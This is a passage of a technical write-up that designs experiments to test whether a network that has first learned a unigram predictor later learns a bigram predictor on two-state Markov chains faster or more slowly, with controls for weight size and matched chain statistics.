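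A sharper test uses doubly stochastic chains. One network first trains on sequences of independent tokens with random frequencies until it matches the unigram predictor. The experimenter then resets its optimiser's running averages and continues training it on doubly stochastic chains, alongside a new network. Both receive the same sequences, so neither gets a stronger bigram signal from the data. The new network has to build its output map without help from token frequencies, while the pretrained network already has one. If the pretrained network reaches the bigram predictor first, something it learned was reusable. If it gets there later, having been a unigram predictor is itself a handicap.

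Prior training also makes the weights larger, and larger weights can shorten a plateau regardless of what they encode. To control for this, a third group should start from random weights of the same overall size as the unigram model's.

The other comparison changes the chains and keeps the starting point. Draw a and b independently, as in the original task, and calculate λ = a + b − 1. For the second group, keep this λ but set

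a = b = (1 + λ)/2.

Both groups then have the same distribution of λ, with density 1 − |λ| between −1 and 1, and counting tokens can help only the first group. This removes part of the confound in the original experiment, where setting a = b also doubled the average of λ².

Matching λ equalises the push on δ between the two groups, but not the push on β. With two states, the push on δ depends only on λ. The push on β also depends on how evenly the chain divides its time between the states, and the division is most even when a = b. The narrower range of a = b proposed earlier matches the push on β but roughly halves the push on δ.

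| Two-state chains | Are token frequencies useful? | Push on δ | Net push on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b independent | Yes | 0.167 | 0.045 |
| a = b, with matched λ | No | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| a = b, between 0.24 and 0.76 | No | 0.090 | 0.045 |

The two designs are more informative together than either is alone. If the unigram predictor made no difference, then under plain gradient descent the networks in the second row should learn somewhat faster than those in the first, and the networks in the third row somewhat more slowly. If the networks in the third row also learned faster than those in the first, despite their weaker signal, the unigram predictor would be the most likely cause of the delay. If the networks in the second row learned more slowly than those in the first, despite their stronger signal, token frequencies would have to be helping.
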